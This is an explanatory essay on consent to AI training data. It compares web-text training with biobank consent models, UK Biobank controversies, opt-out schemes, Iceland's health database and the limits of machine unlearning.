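# Consent to AI training data, and its effect on the values models learn

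## Why consent to training data is disputed

The dispute over consent to AI training data is about whether the people who wrote the text used to train AI models should have a say in that use, and what form that say should take. A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of writing, including news reports, forum threads, encyclopaedia articles, shop pages, books and computer code. Most of the people who wrote this material did so for other purposes, and developers asked very few of them for permission.

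Many people object to AI training without consent when they are asked about it. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether companies should be free to train on public material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. The public was much more opposed, with 90% saying no and 4% saying yes, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. The respondents were recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe, so the percentages don't represent any country's population.

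Medical researchers have argued over a closely related problem for decades. They hold blood, tissue and health records that patients gave for one purpose and that scientists now want to use for another. Their approaches have ranged from asking each person about each study to using the material without asking. How much AI developers can learn from their experience depends on how models are made and what consent is for.

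### From web page to model

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. They also draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) report in *Consent in Crisis* that the archive holds hundreds of billions of pages collected since 2008. Raw pages are full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers filter them heavily. The remaining text is the corpus on which the model trains.

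Most companies do not publish the details of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these details for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team assembled about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can write grammatical, informed and often well-argued prose on almost any subject.

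Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. Olmo 3's post-training used worked examples of good answers, pairs of stronger and weaker answers to the same question, and trial and error with rewards for success. Other developers add written principles and ratings from human judges.

"Model values" here means the moral and political judgements and priorities that a model shows across its answers. For example, a chatbot has such a value if it regularly puts personal freedom ahead of family duty when users ask about an ageing parent. The term does not imply that the model holds values as a person would. How much these values come from the corpus or from post-training is an empirical question. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on corpus building, credits pretraining with most of a model's general linguistic competence, but we can infer little from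 that competence about which opinions the model will express.

### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A website owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which parts of the site crawlers may or may not fetch. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made it a formal standard. The rules can differ by crawler, so a newspaper can allow Google's search crawler and disallow OpenAI's. A compliant crawler reads the file first and follows the rules under its own name or, if there are none, the rules for all crawlers. It may fetch any page that no rule matches, or the whole site if there is no robots.txt.

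A crawler can simply ignore a site's robots.txt file. The standard states that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The rules also cover only the fetching of a page, not what happens to it afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google made this point in a video in October 2026.

A newer proposal is meant to fill that gap. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The draft adds a single robots.txt entry that a site can use to state whether participating developers may train on its content. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training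 preferences* calls this a "voluntary effort". According to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the task force has not approved the draft and Meta has made no commitment. Abu-Fadel also reports a complaint by Paul Bannister of the publishing-services company Raptive that the four companies have not promised to avoid text from outside scrapers or from Common Crawl. A developer may therefore still get a copy of a page from one of these sources after the site has refused permission.

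In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee and Hong (2025) examined a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and found that owners signal refusal through copyright notices, watermarks and terms of service as well as robots.txt. The people who build such collections do not fully respect these signals as a whole. Site-level signals are also controlled by the site, so someone who posts on a forum cannot edit its robots.txt to refuse consent.

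### What consent changes

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon's incision would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. Philosophers sometimes call this the moral "magic" of consent, a phrase used in *Informed Consent*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Nir Eyal revised in 2025. According to Eyal, a person always consents to an act *under a certain description*. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another reason. Much of the dispute over training data comes from this limit on what consent covers.

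Valid consent usually requires that a person has the relevant information, understands it, decides voluntarily and is competent to decide. A long form may disclose every risk without helping the reader understand them. Online terms have the same problem, and Loakman and Lin note that platforms claim their users' consent to AI training when many of those users do not know what they accepted. Someone who wrote a blog post in 2009 lacked even the relevant information, because nobody could have told them about language models at the time.

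Silence can count as agreement where a shared convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out an arm. Probably no such convention covers AI training. Longpre and colleagues audited the permissions of about 14,000 web domains and explicitly declined to say that a site without restrictions has consented.

People who disagree about training data often disagree about why consent matters at all. If its purpose is to protect people from harm, a single forum post among trillions of tokens seems to need little of it. Eyal raises the same puzzle about experiments on stored tissue, where the donor's health is no longer at stake. If the purpose is to give people authority over what is theirs, or to keep a powerful party from doing as it likes with a weaker one, the small size of the harm doesn't make consent less important.

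Data use can be legal without meaningful consent. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish autonomous authorization, in which a person knowingly and freely permits something, from effective consent, which satisfies the rules of a legal system or an institution. A hurried click on "I agree" may meet those rules even if the user did not understand what they were permitting. The law also allows many uses without consent. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point out that European data protection law has recognised other grounds since at least 1995. India's data protection act has a closed list of exceptions to consent, which includes medical emergencies and court orders but not training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that, unless the original consent covered training, a company must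 obtain fresh consent or anonymise existing customer data before training on it.

A copyright licence is different again. It comes from whoever owns the right to copy a work, which may be a publisher, and sometimes the law requires no licence. Loakman and Lin give the example of Anthropic, which lawfully obtained printed books and scanned them, following a fair-use precedent from Google's book-scanning project. Common Crawl offers its archive free for any purpose, including commercial use, according to *CORTEX* (2026), another paper on corpus building. But Common Crawl did not write the pages in its archive, and it cannot consent on behalf of the people who did.

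### Secondary use, and why biobanks made it permanent

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected or published for. Patients recognise this practice when it involves their clinical records. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) gathers online posts about such records, including one that reads, "Basically they want your data to train their new robo doc."

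A researcher with a single leftover sample might go back to the patient and ask. But a biobank, a store of human samples and linked health data, keeps its samples for decades for studies that nobody has designed yet. A tube of blood frozen in 1985 can yield a complete genome sequence today, and a consent form from 1985 could hardly have described that study or what it might reveal about the donor's relatives. By the time a researcher can name the use, the donor may have moved away or died. One response is broad consent, a single agreement to a range of future uses within stated limits.

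AI models are already being trained on data that people gave for research. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns AI models built on brain recordings, finds that the terms attached to shared datasets vary greatly. Some forbid trying to identify participants, while others permit "future research on health and disease" in general and occasionally commercial use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats it as an open and difficult question whether consent to one research project lets anyone add the data to a general scientific model with unforeseen uses.

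### How far web text resembles a biobank

Voice recordings and text are most alike in that their future uses are unknown. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who permits recordings for audiobooks and whose voice could then be imitated to deliver hate speech or financial advice. Similarly, someone who writes a recipe or a political rant cannot list what a model will do with the patterns in that text.

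A large biobank has very many donors, but a training corpus has more contributors than anyone can count. The three corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited have over 10 million web domains in common, and one domain may host thousands of writers. Each contribution is also tiny. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, a 1,000-word post makes up about one part in 4.5 billion of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Removing it would have no measurable effect, and the same is true of nearly every other post, although together they make up the whole corpus.

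A biobank is also a better comparison for web text than a clinical trial, because secondary use, such as studying blood already in storage, involves no new intrusion on the body. *Consentful-by-design* (2026) borrows from healthcare more broadly, applying its principles of autonomy, transparency and beneficence to people whose work generative AI draws on.

The most obvious difference between training text and donated blood is that people published the text. A blogger, for example, wants strangers to read the blog. Defenders of training can add that a person who reads a public page and learns from it needs no permission. But the two sides dispute whether training counts as the kind of reading that publication invites. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) also stresses that not everything a crawler can reach is legally public.

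A study may misjudge how common a disease is if some kinds of donor are missing from its biobank. Unlike blood samples, text expresses opinions, so a model trained on a corpus that lacks some kinds of writer may end up with different judgements about right and wrong.

Web text also differs from medical data in who uses it and for what. The user is often a company, and Loakman and Lin suggest that the public objects partly to private profit from unpaid work. Some medical datasets also allow commercial use, so this difference is one of degree. The difference in purpose is sharper, because a biobank study usually answers a question about a disease, whereas a language model answers questions on almost any subject and may compete with the people whose writing it was trained on.

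### Two questions that can conflict

The dispute is about who must agree before a developer may train on a text, and whether asking for consent distorts the values the model learns. A rule that requires consent from the right people can still distort those values.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of the texts on a moral issue take one view and 70% take the opposite view. If 40% of the writers in the smaller camp refuse to have their texts used for training, but only 10% in the larger camp do, the smaller camp's share of the remaining text falls to about 22%. Every refuser's wish is respected, but people in the smaller camp who never objected also see their view lose share. If both camps refused at the same rate, the corpus would shrink but the shares would not change. The effect on a model's values therefore depends on whether refusers differ from other writers in relevant ways, which medical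 researchers call consent bias, and on whether the shift in the text survives post-training.

On the web, a whole site often refuses on behalf of everyone who writes there. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that respect robots.txt to shift from news, social media and forums towards the pages of organisations and shops. When a forum blocks crawlers, its members' writing is excluded whatever they would have chosen. A developer who ignores refusals keeps the original mix of sources but uses writing from those who refused.

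Some people who refuse consent may do so solely to stay out of the model. Others might like their outlook to influence what chatbots tell the public but still not want to give a company their writing. A robots.txt file can only allow or disallow crawling, so this second group can't use it to express both preferences.

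## Asking each person, for one use or for many

A website owner uses a robots.txt file to give one answer for the whole site. Biobanks have usually asked each donor in person, which allows a fuller answer. Ethicists who agree that the individual must decide still disagree about how much the individual has to know. Some think a donor can agree only to a study that has been described to them. Others think a donor can let an institution choose among studies nobody has thought of yet, provided the donor understands how it will choose.

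### The case for specific consent

Specific consent is a person's agreement to one use after hearing it described. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, call it the traditional model in medicine, in which researchers seek consent before each study. They trace the concern behind it to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, under which a research subject must have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of what the experiment involves.

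Applied to a biobank, the argument runs like this:

1. Research on a person's samples or records needs that person's valid consent.
2. Consent is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, in enough detail to judge it by their own values.
3. When a donor joins a biobank, nobody can describe most of the studies that will later use the donor's samples.
4. So the donor's signature cannot authorise those studies, and researchers must come back and ask about each one.

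Almost everyone accepts that the later studies are unknown, but people disagree about how much detail valid consent needs. The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason has argued that the more general a consent becomes, the less informed it is. Bjørn Hofmann, Timothy Caulfield and Blake Murdoch have also criticised broad consent. The problem is harder because a donor's values and medical record can both change over time. Someone who at 45 gives researchers access to their future records cannot know whether those records will include an addiction or a psychiatric admission.

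The usual objection to asking for consent to each use is that people would get too many requests. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, point out that researchers may reuse stored samples in dozens or hundreds of projects a year. UK Biobank holds samples and health data from half a million British adults, and BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports over 18,000 research papers based on its data. Researchers have had access since 2012, so if every paper had needed its own consent, each participant would have received more than three requests a day. The true figure would be lower, because one project can produce several papers, but still more than most people would read. People who receive too many requests tend to agree out of habit, a problem known as consent fatigue, so asking them no longer protects them.

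Mikkelsen and colleagues also object that, under specific consent, donors learn about the wrong risks. In a study of treadmill exercise, the danger comes from the treadmill and the biopsy needle, so a description of the study covers the risk. Once a biobank has stored a blood sample, the main dangers are that someone leaks the data or that the research offends the donor's values. Both depend more on the biobank's security and policies than on the details of any one study.

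Wiertz and Boldt accept this point about leaks but reply that self-determination includes deciding which research purposes to support, as well as avoiding harm. The reply is fair, although Mikkelsen and colleagues do say that consent should prevent offences against the donor's values. They think the biobank's rules are the way to prevent them.

### Agreeing to a process

Defenders of broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a range of future uses, accept that the donor doesn't know what the later studies will be. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes this as consent to governance rather than to research. The donor makes a considered choice to enter the scheme and be governed by it. Donors can find out when they sign what the biobank is for, who approves its projects and how to leave. If the consent is to this governance, donors know what they are agreeing to.

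People often delegate decisions in this way. A saver may tell a fund manager to avoid tobacco companies and keep the risk low, then let the manager pick the shares, and we still regard the saver as having consented to each purchase. But a saver mostly wants a return, so money can make up for a manager's mistake. It can't make up for a donor's discovery that her blood helped a project she considers wicked. The argument is therefore more convincing when donors can better predict the kinds of research the process will approve.

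Mark Sheehan, Gert Helgesson and other philosophers have defended broad consent, and its defenders generally attach conditions. In 2006 Mats Hansson and colleagues accepted it if the biobank handles personal data safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves both new studies and changes to the biobank's authority. Mikkelsen and colleagues want broad consent to be "deep", with strong ethical review and continuing communication with donors. Together, the conditions are a stated scope, independent review, information over time and a right to withdraw.

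The conditions depend on one another. Without a scope, the donor has given what Wiertz and Boldt call general consent, which doesn't restrict the aims of the research. A scope does little to limit research unless somebody independent checks projects against it. A donor who never hears what the biobank is doing has no reason to use the right to withdraw.

### Tiered, dynamic, meta and demonstrated consent

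Several proposals give donors more control than broad consent does, without requiring a new request for every study. A donor might, for example, be glad to help cancer research but refuse anything with a military use.

Under tiered consent, a donor answers questions when she joins a biobank. They might cover which diseases researchers may study, whether the biobank may share her data with other institutions, and whether she wants to hear about unexpected findings. The biobank then uses her sample only in studies that fit her answers. Mikkelsen and colleagues object that research rarely fits neat categories such as public or private. They add that a donor who misunderstands the categories will give consent that doesn't match her wishes.

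Dynamic consent moves the process to an online platform. In the version that keeps specific consent, researchers post an explanation of each new study and the platform sends it to the donor. She can ask questions, and may also take a short multiple-choice test of her understanding, before agreeing or refusing from home. She can change her mind later on the same platform. This saves researchers a lot of work, but the donor has just as much to read, so consent fatigue is still a risk.

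Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta consent, which lets the donor decide how she wants to be asked. She could give broad consent to publicly funded cancer research and require a specific request for anything with a military application. The platform would then contact her only about military-related studies. This suits her better than the other arrangements, but somebody still has to identify which studies have a military application before they begin.

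*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more recent model, called demonstrated consent. The donor first gives ordinary broad consent, after a human researcher has checked that she is willing. The biobank then links her sample to a unique digital token on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. Each time researchers use the sample, the ledger gains an entry on the study's aims, methods and risks. A chatbot explains these entries to the donor whenever she wants, and she can then modify or revoke her consent. She doesn't have to manage a list of preferences. Caspar Barnes, the lead author, is affiliated with a company called AminoChain as well as Harvard Medical School.

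The same journal published a set of commentaries, most of them wary. In *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) note that a permanent ledger conflicts with the right to erasure in European data protection law and that chatbots sometimes invent facts. They also ask why the system needs a blockchain, since an ordinary database would seem to do the same job if donors see only the chatbot and cannot inspect the ledger. In another commentary, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues (2025) worry that if a chatbot words its explanation differently for each donor, donors will have read different things before giving what the biobank treats as the same consent.

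The database objection looks hard to answer, but it doesn't affect the most useful part of the proposal, a readable record of what researchers have done with donors' samples. Donors under broad consent would benefit from that record whatever technology stored it.

### What UK Biobank's participants agreed to

UK Biobank uses broad consent. Participants who signed its *Consent Form* (2006) allowed long-term use of their health records, blood and urine for "health-related research purposes", even after their incapacity or death. They gave up all rights to the samples and accepted that they would not profit if the research led to a commercial treatment. The stated purpose was to support research into the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and "the promotion of health throughout society".

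Under the terms in UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010), participants could not permit some types of research and refuse others, which ruled out tiered consent. Approved researchers could include people working in "commercial companies looking for new treatments". Insurance companies and employers would not receive "any individual's information, samples or test results" unless a court ordered it. UK Biobank also promised that an independent Ethics and Governance Council would monitor how the resource developed.

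*Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) reports that UK Biobank has since replaced that council with an in-house advisory committee. If broad consent is consent to governance, this change matters a good deal, because participants had agreed to a scheme with an outside monitor. Hansson and colleagues wanted changes of this sort to require an ethics board's approval.

### The dispute over insurers and embryo screening

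Barn, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that UK Biobank has allowed uses that break the terms on which people joined. Part of the argument concerns what participants could have understood from the consent documents, whose only example of commercial use is the search for new treatments. That example suggests drug companies, but UK Biobank also approved projects by insurance companies and consumer DNA-testing firms, including 23andMe, which obtained access twice in 2022. People always consent to a use as it is described to them, so in Barn's view an agreement to research on treatments does not cover an insurer's analysis of risk.

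Barn also argues that insurers' projects may fall outside UK Biobank's purpose even if the original consent was valid. Insurers want genetic information to price risk more accurately. If they rely on it, people with a high genetic risk could face unaffordable premiums or find that no company will cover them. Barn doubts that this promotes the health of society.

UK Biobank had answered the main charge about insurers two years earlier, after a newspaper investigation. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies* quotes Professor Rory Collins, who led UK Biobank, as saying that every participant had agreed to let approved researchers from universities or companies use the data for health research that served the public. UK Biobank also defended the insurers' projects as health research, arguing that better assessment of disease risk is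 in the public interest.

The Guardian's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* reports that until February 2006 UK Biobank's website promised that insurers would not get access even to anonymised data. UK Biobank replied that it had made this promise before recruitment formally began and that volunteers received revised information when they enrolled. The revised documents allowed private firms to use anonymised data for health-related research but did not mention insurers among those firms.

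UK Biobank announced in a newsletter to participants, *Our global research community*, that from January 2025 it would no longer approve applications from insurance companies. It made the decision after advice from its ethics committee and a group of participants. Barn's paper appeared six months later.

Barn's complaint that participants were poorly informed seems stronger than the claim that insurers were outside the stated purpose. The words "could include" introduce an example, and "the promotion of health" is wide enough to cover a study of disease risk by almost anyone. But participants who had read about insurers only in a promise to withhold data from them had little reason to expect that insurers would be among the approved researchers. Barn uses the documents, an early consultation and the public outcry to infer what participants understood, but did not survey them.

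A researcher who obtained UK Biobank data in 2015 to study the genetics of height, body mass and cognitive ability later co-founded a company that screens embryos during fertility treatment. The company now screens only for disease risk. UK Biobank approved another firm, Heliospect Genomics, in 2023. Undercover reporters found that Heliospect claimed it could help parents gain "more than six IQ points" in a child. Barn thinks that most participants would not have agreed to this and that such screening is against the public interest, though some philosophers defend it.

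Specific consent would probably not have solved this problem. A participant asked in 2015 would have read about a study of complex traits and might well have said yes. Barn concedes that objectionable later uses are hard to foresee at the time of approval and that closer ethical review might not catch them. Barn suggests restricting research more tightly and telling participants plainly that such uses may follow.

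In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues draw a related lesson from their UK Biobank case study. Managers who try to fit a new activity to the wording of an old consent may neglect to ask whether it fits what participants thought they had agreed to.

### Keeping half a million people informed

In April 2026, UK Biobank faced a test of how well it could keep its participants informed. It learned that sellers on a Chinese consumer website were offering participants' de-identified data, meaning records without names or other direct identifiers. One listing advertised records on all 500,000 participants. The site removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data from them.

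UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the affair in June. The organisation had written to every participant so that each could decide whether to stay, and few had asked to leave. UK Biobank is well funded and had recruited its participants face to face, but it still had trouble reaching them all. The committee found that contacting people had taken too long and told UK Biobank to seek contact details for every participant.

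UK Biobank's access rules also leave gaps in what the public can find out. Since 2024, most researchers have had to work on its online platform instead of downloading the data. The campaign group medConfidential complained in its *Annex 4* (2026) that it was still unclear which projects were exempt, and why.

### Terms of service, open licences and volunteers

An AI developer who wants to show that writers agreed to have their text used for training can point to a platform's terms of service, an open licence, or contributors who wrote text for that purpose. None of these arrangements meets all the conditions for broad consent.

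Terms of service are the weakest form of consent. A user accepts them when opening an account, and they usually give the platform a wide licence to store, adapt and share whatever the user posts. Many users never learn what they accepted, so their click may be only what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, meaning consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Platforms also commonly reserve the right to revise their terms and treat continued use as acceptance, which is like a biobank widening its scope after it has collected the blood.

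People who publish under an open licence make a more deliberate choice than most forum users, because they knowingly permit uses they cannot foresee. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes standard licences that let anyone copy and reuse a work. Most require users to credit the author, and some forbid commercial use or altered copies. Wikipedia's contributors, for example, publish under a licence that allows commercial reuse with credit, provided that adapted versions carry the same licence.

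An open licence is doubtful evidence of consent to training. Someone who licensed an article in 2008 probably had reprints or translations in mind. Language models usually answer without crediting the thousands of authors they learned from, so a writer who asked for credit can fairly say that the developer ignored a condition of the licence. The developer may reply that copyright law permits training without a licence, so the conditions don't apply. That argument may succeed in court, but a developer who relies on it gives up the claim that the writer consented. The licence also covers only copyright, so it doesn't show whether people mentioned in the text would object.

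Volunteers come closest to specific consent. In 2023, OpenAssistant published about 161,000 messages that more than 13,500 volunteers had written or rated, knowing they would be used to train a chatbot. Even at 200 tokens a message, the collection would amount to only about one part in 190,000 of the training mix for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's model. A set this size can help with post-training but cannot replace a pretraining corpus. The project also released the messages under an open licence, so other developers can use them for models the volunteers had never heard of.

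### Whether a general-purpose model has a scope

UK Biobank's scope is wide, but its Access Committee can refuse a project that has nothing to do with health. It is harder to say what would fall outside the scope of a model that answers questions on almost any subject.

A consent form could name the training run. "We will use your posts to train Olmo 3" identifies one developer and one act, and in that sense it is as specific as any medical consent. But the writer learns very little from it about how people will use the finished model. They may use it to draft a eulogy, write malware or argue against everything the writer believes. The embryo-screening case involved one unexpected application of approved research, whereas a general-purpose model is designed for applications its makers have not listed.

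A developer could also define the scope of consent by excluding certain uses, for instance by promising that nobody will use the model for weapons or political advertising. Many AI companies already publish similar rules for their customers. These rules are weak as terms of consent because the company can change them, and can enforce them only while it controls access to the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them and ignore the rules.

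Tiered consent would have the same problem. A writer might agree to non-profit training and refuse commercial training. But companies freely use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit, so the writer's text could still be used to train a commercial model. Mikkelsen and colleagues' complaint that projects don't fit neat categories applies at least as strongly to AI.

Consent to train a general-purpose model is therefore closer to general consent than to broad consent, unless the developer accepts binding limits on how people may use the model. General consent might still be valid if the person understood how open-ended it was. Barn cites a similar argument by Matti Häyry and colleagues, who think broad consent may be justifiable if participants understand that researchers might use their data for purposes the participants find repugnant. To ask writers honestly, a developer would likewise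 have to tell them that their words may help a model do things they would hate, and that nobody can list those things.

### Review and information for writers

A biobank committee judges each project before researchers receive any data. Text usually gets no such review. A platform's managers decide for themselves whether to sell or share users' posts, and no committee approves each reuse of an openly licensed work. An outside board could review training runs, but most of the uses that trouble writers come later, when customers use the model. To match the biobank's review, the board would have to keep reviewing uses after the model's release and have the power to stop them.

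Writers also get little information over time about how their work is used. Most developers keep their training data secret, so a writer has no way to learn whether it includes a particular post. The Allen Institute publishes its training data and offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in a model's answer that match the training text word for word. A writer could use it to discover that a model had repeated one of her sentences, but not to learn how her posts affected an answer that doesn't repeat them.

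Dynamic or meta consent for text would also need a way to contact writers. UK Biobank still lacks some participants' contact details, even though it recruited from health service records. Many forum members used pseudonyms and registered with email addresses they no longer use. These forms of consent could work for people who contribute to a new corpus through an account, but would hardly work for text already on the web.

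### Withdrawal before and after training

Participants who withdraw from UK Biobank can ask for no further contact, no further access to their health records, or "no further use". If they choose "no further use", UK Biobank destroys their samples and stops giving researchers their data, but it cannot remove the data from analyses already done. Our Future Health, a newer British programme, sets the same limit in *How can I leave the programme?*. Before 2024, researchers also routinely downloaded UK Biobank data to their own computers, and the Oversight Committee could recommend deleting these copies only "as far as possible".

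For text, withdrawal can fail before any training takes place. An author can stop offering a work under a Creative Commons licence but cannot cancel the rights of people who already hold copies. Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, publish their answers under such a licence. When the site announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

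After training, the effect of withdrawing consent depends on whether the model counts as a finished analysis. A developer can argue that training is like a completed study, so withdrawal should affect only future models. A writer can answer that a company runs its model every day and charges for it, which looks more like continuing use than a published paper does. Biobank practice leans towards the developer, since the standard terms would let researchers keep a disease-risk predictor they had already built with a participant's data. But those terms were written with research papers in mind, and the writer's argument has some force against such predictors too.

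Even a developer willing to remove someone's writing from a trained model would find it difficult. During pretraining, each stretch of text slightly changes billions of the model's internal numbers, and every later change builds on the earlier ones. A blog post is therefore not stored in one place in the model, as a blood sample is in a freezer. Other pages may also have quoted the post, and deleting the original leaves those quotations in the corpus.

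Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data. For a large model, this is far too expensive to do each time someone withdraws, although a developer can collect the requests and apply them to the next model. A cheaper variant divides the corpus into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one of them. However, each model then learns from much less text, which is a serious handicap for a language model.

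The Allen Institute released FlexOlmo, which uses a related design, in 2025. Each data owner trains a separate module on its own material, and the modules work together as one model. If an owner withdraws, the developer can leave out that owner's module without retraining the others. The design suits a publisher or a hospital with a large collection, but a module for every forum member would be impractical. Leaving out a module also doesn't remove text that was already used to train the shared part of the model.

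Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. One simple version reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less probable. In *TOFU* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. None of the basic methods they tested was effective.

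Unlearning can also appear to work when it hasn't. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after unlearning, then again after compressing them by storing their internal numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Before compression, models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After the strongest compression, the figure rose to 83%, which suggests that the unlearning had hidden much of the information without removing it.

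These experiments measure whether a model can still produce particular facts or passages. A person who withdraws political essays may care more about the essays' effect on the model's values. That effect is much harder to identify because thousands of other writers may have made the same arguments. Even if the model can no longer quote the essays, it may still give the answers they helped to shape.

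## Using data unless someone objects

Under an opt-out scheme, an organisation uses everyone's data by default and leaves out the people who object. These schemes rely on people objecting before the organisation uses their data, because withdrawing a text after training can usually affect only the next model.

### The case for opt-out

Opt-out keeps much of what people value in consent, since everyone can still refuse. It also takes far less work, because nobody has to trace and persuade millions of people. Few people usually opt out, so the data stay nearly complete.

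Another argument for opt-out is that it can make fewer mistakes about what people want. Many people never answer requests of any kind, so any default will get some of them wrong. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 900 are happy for researchers to use their records and 100 are not, and that 80% of each group never act. An opt-in scheme leaves out 720 willing people, whereas an opt-out scheme includes 80 unwilling ones. Opt-out makes fewer mistakes in this example whatever the rate of inaction, provided it is the same in both groups.

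The two mistakes may not be equally bad. If using an unwilling person's data is *k* times as bad as leaving out a willing person's, opt-out does better only when the willing outnumber the unwilling by more than *k* to one. In the example, it does better as long as *k* is below nine. The willing may be the minority for AI training, since most of the public in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training without explicit consent. If writers feel the same way about their own texts, opt-in does better.

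This argument supports opt-out as a rule that gets most cases right, even though the 80 unwilling people never permitted anything. It doesn't depend on what silence means. A defender who wants to say that the scheme wrongs nobody needs the stronger claim that people who stay silent have consented, which is the idea behind presumed consent.

### When silence can count as permission

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they heard the question, knew when to answer and could have objected without much trouble.

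For data, silence might count as permission under four conditions:

1. People know about the use and about their right to refuse.
2. Refusing is easy.
3. The organisation honours refusals.
4. Silence has no other likely cause, such as illness, confusion or an unopened letter.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A chairman can see that his board members are awake, but a health service with millions of patients can't tell which of them read its leaflet and had no objection and which never saw it.

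### What defaults reveal

Much of the evidence about silence comes from research on defaults, the settings that apply when a person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group started as non-donors (opt-in), another started as donors (opt-out), and a third had to choose without a default. People in the first two groups could switch with a click. In the opt-in group, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

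People who don't opt out may simply have no strong view, since a click takes almost no effort and anyone with a real objection would make it. Another interpretation is that opt-out defaults take advantage of people who miss the question, put it off, or take the default as advice from someone who knows better.

The group without a default had to state a preference, and its answers were close to the opt-out result. Most people who stayed silent under opt-out would therefore probably have said yes if asked. Under opt-in, nearly half of the likely donors never clicked to opt in, so their silence didn't mean they objected. But the choice was hypothetical, and every participant had the question on screen, whereas most privacy notices get less attention. Organ donation is also a popular cause, so the experiment doesn't show that silence would match people's wishes about a use most of them dislike.

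Even if someone really doesn't care whether their data is used, that isn't permission. A man may not care whether his neighbour borrows his ladder, but he hasn't lent it until he says so. The difference matters mainly if consent exists to give people authority over what is theirs, rather than only to prevent harm.

### Iceland's presumed consent

In December 1998, Iceland's parliament authorised a Health Sector Database that would hold coded medical records of the entire population under presumed consent. A private company, deCODE Genetics, received the exclusive licence and planned to link the records to family trees and genetic data. The first proposal required no individual consent. *Coding and Consent* (Árnason, 2004) reports that the government added an opt-out after pressure at home and abroad.

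Icelanders had six months to object before their records could be added to the national health database. Those who objected later could keep new information out but could not have earlier entries erased. Lewis reports in *Iceland's Public Supports Database But Scientists Object* that only about 9,000 of 270,000 residents had opted out by the June 1999 deadline, and polls put support at 88%. Four years later, the number of objectors had reached 20,426, about 7% of the population.

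The project's defenders argued that requiring explicit consent would make the database less useful, and that coding already protected people's privacy. Árnason replies that under research ethics, some loss of quality is acceptable if getting consent requires it. Coding protects people's interests, but he thinks respecting their moral status requires asking them. The data were also less anonymous than the government suggested, because a key could link them back to individuals.

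Supporters also argued that the long national debate and the polls showed "community consent". But in a Gallup poll a month before the vote, only 13% of the population said they understood the issue well. Every household later received an official leaflet, so knowledge may have improved before the deadline. Even so, the people least likely to follow a national debate, such as those who are severely ill or cannot read, are among those research rules most need to protect.

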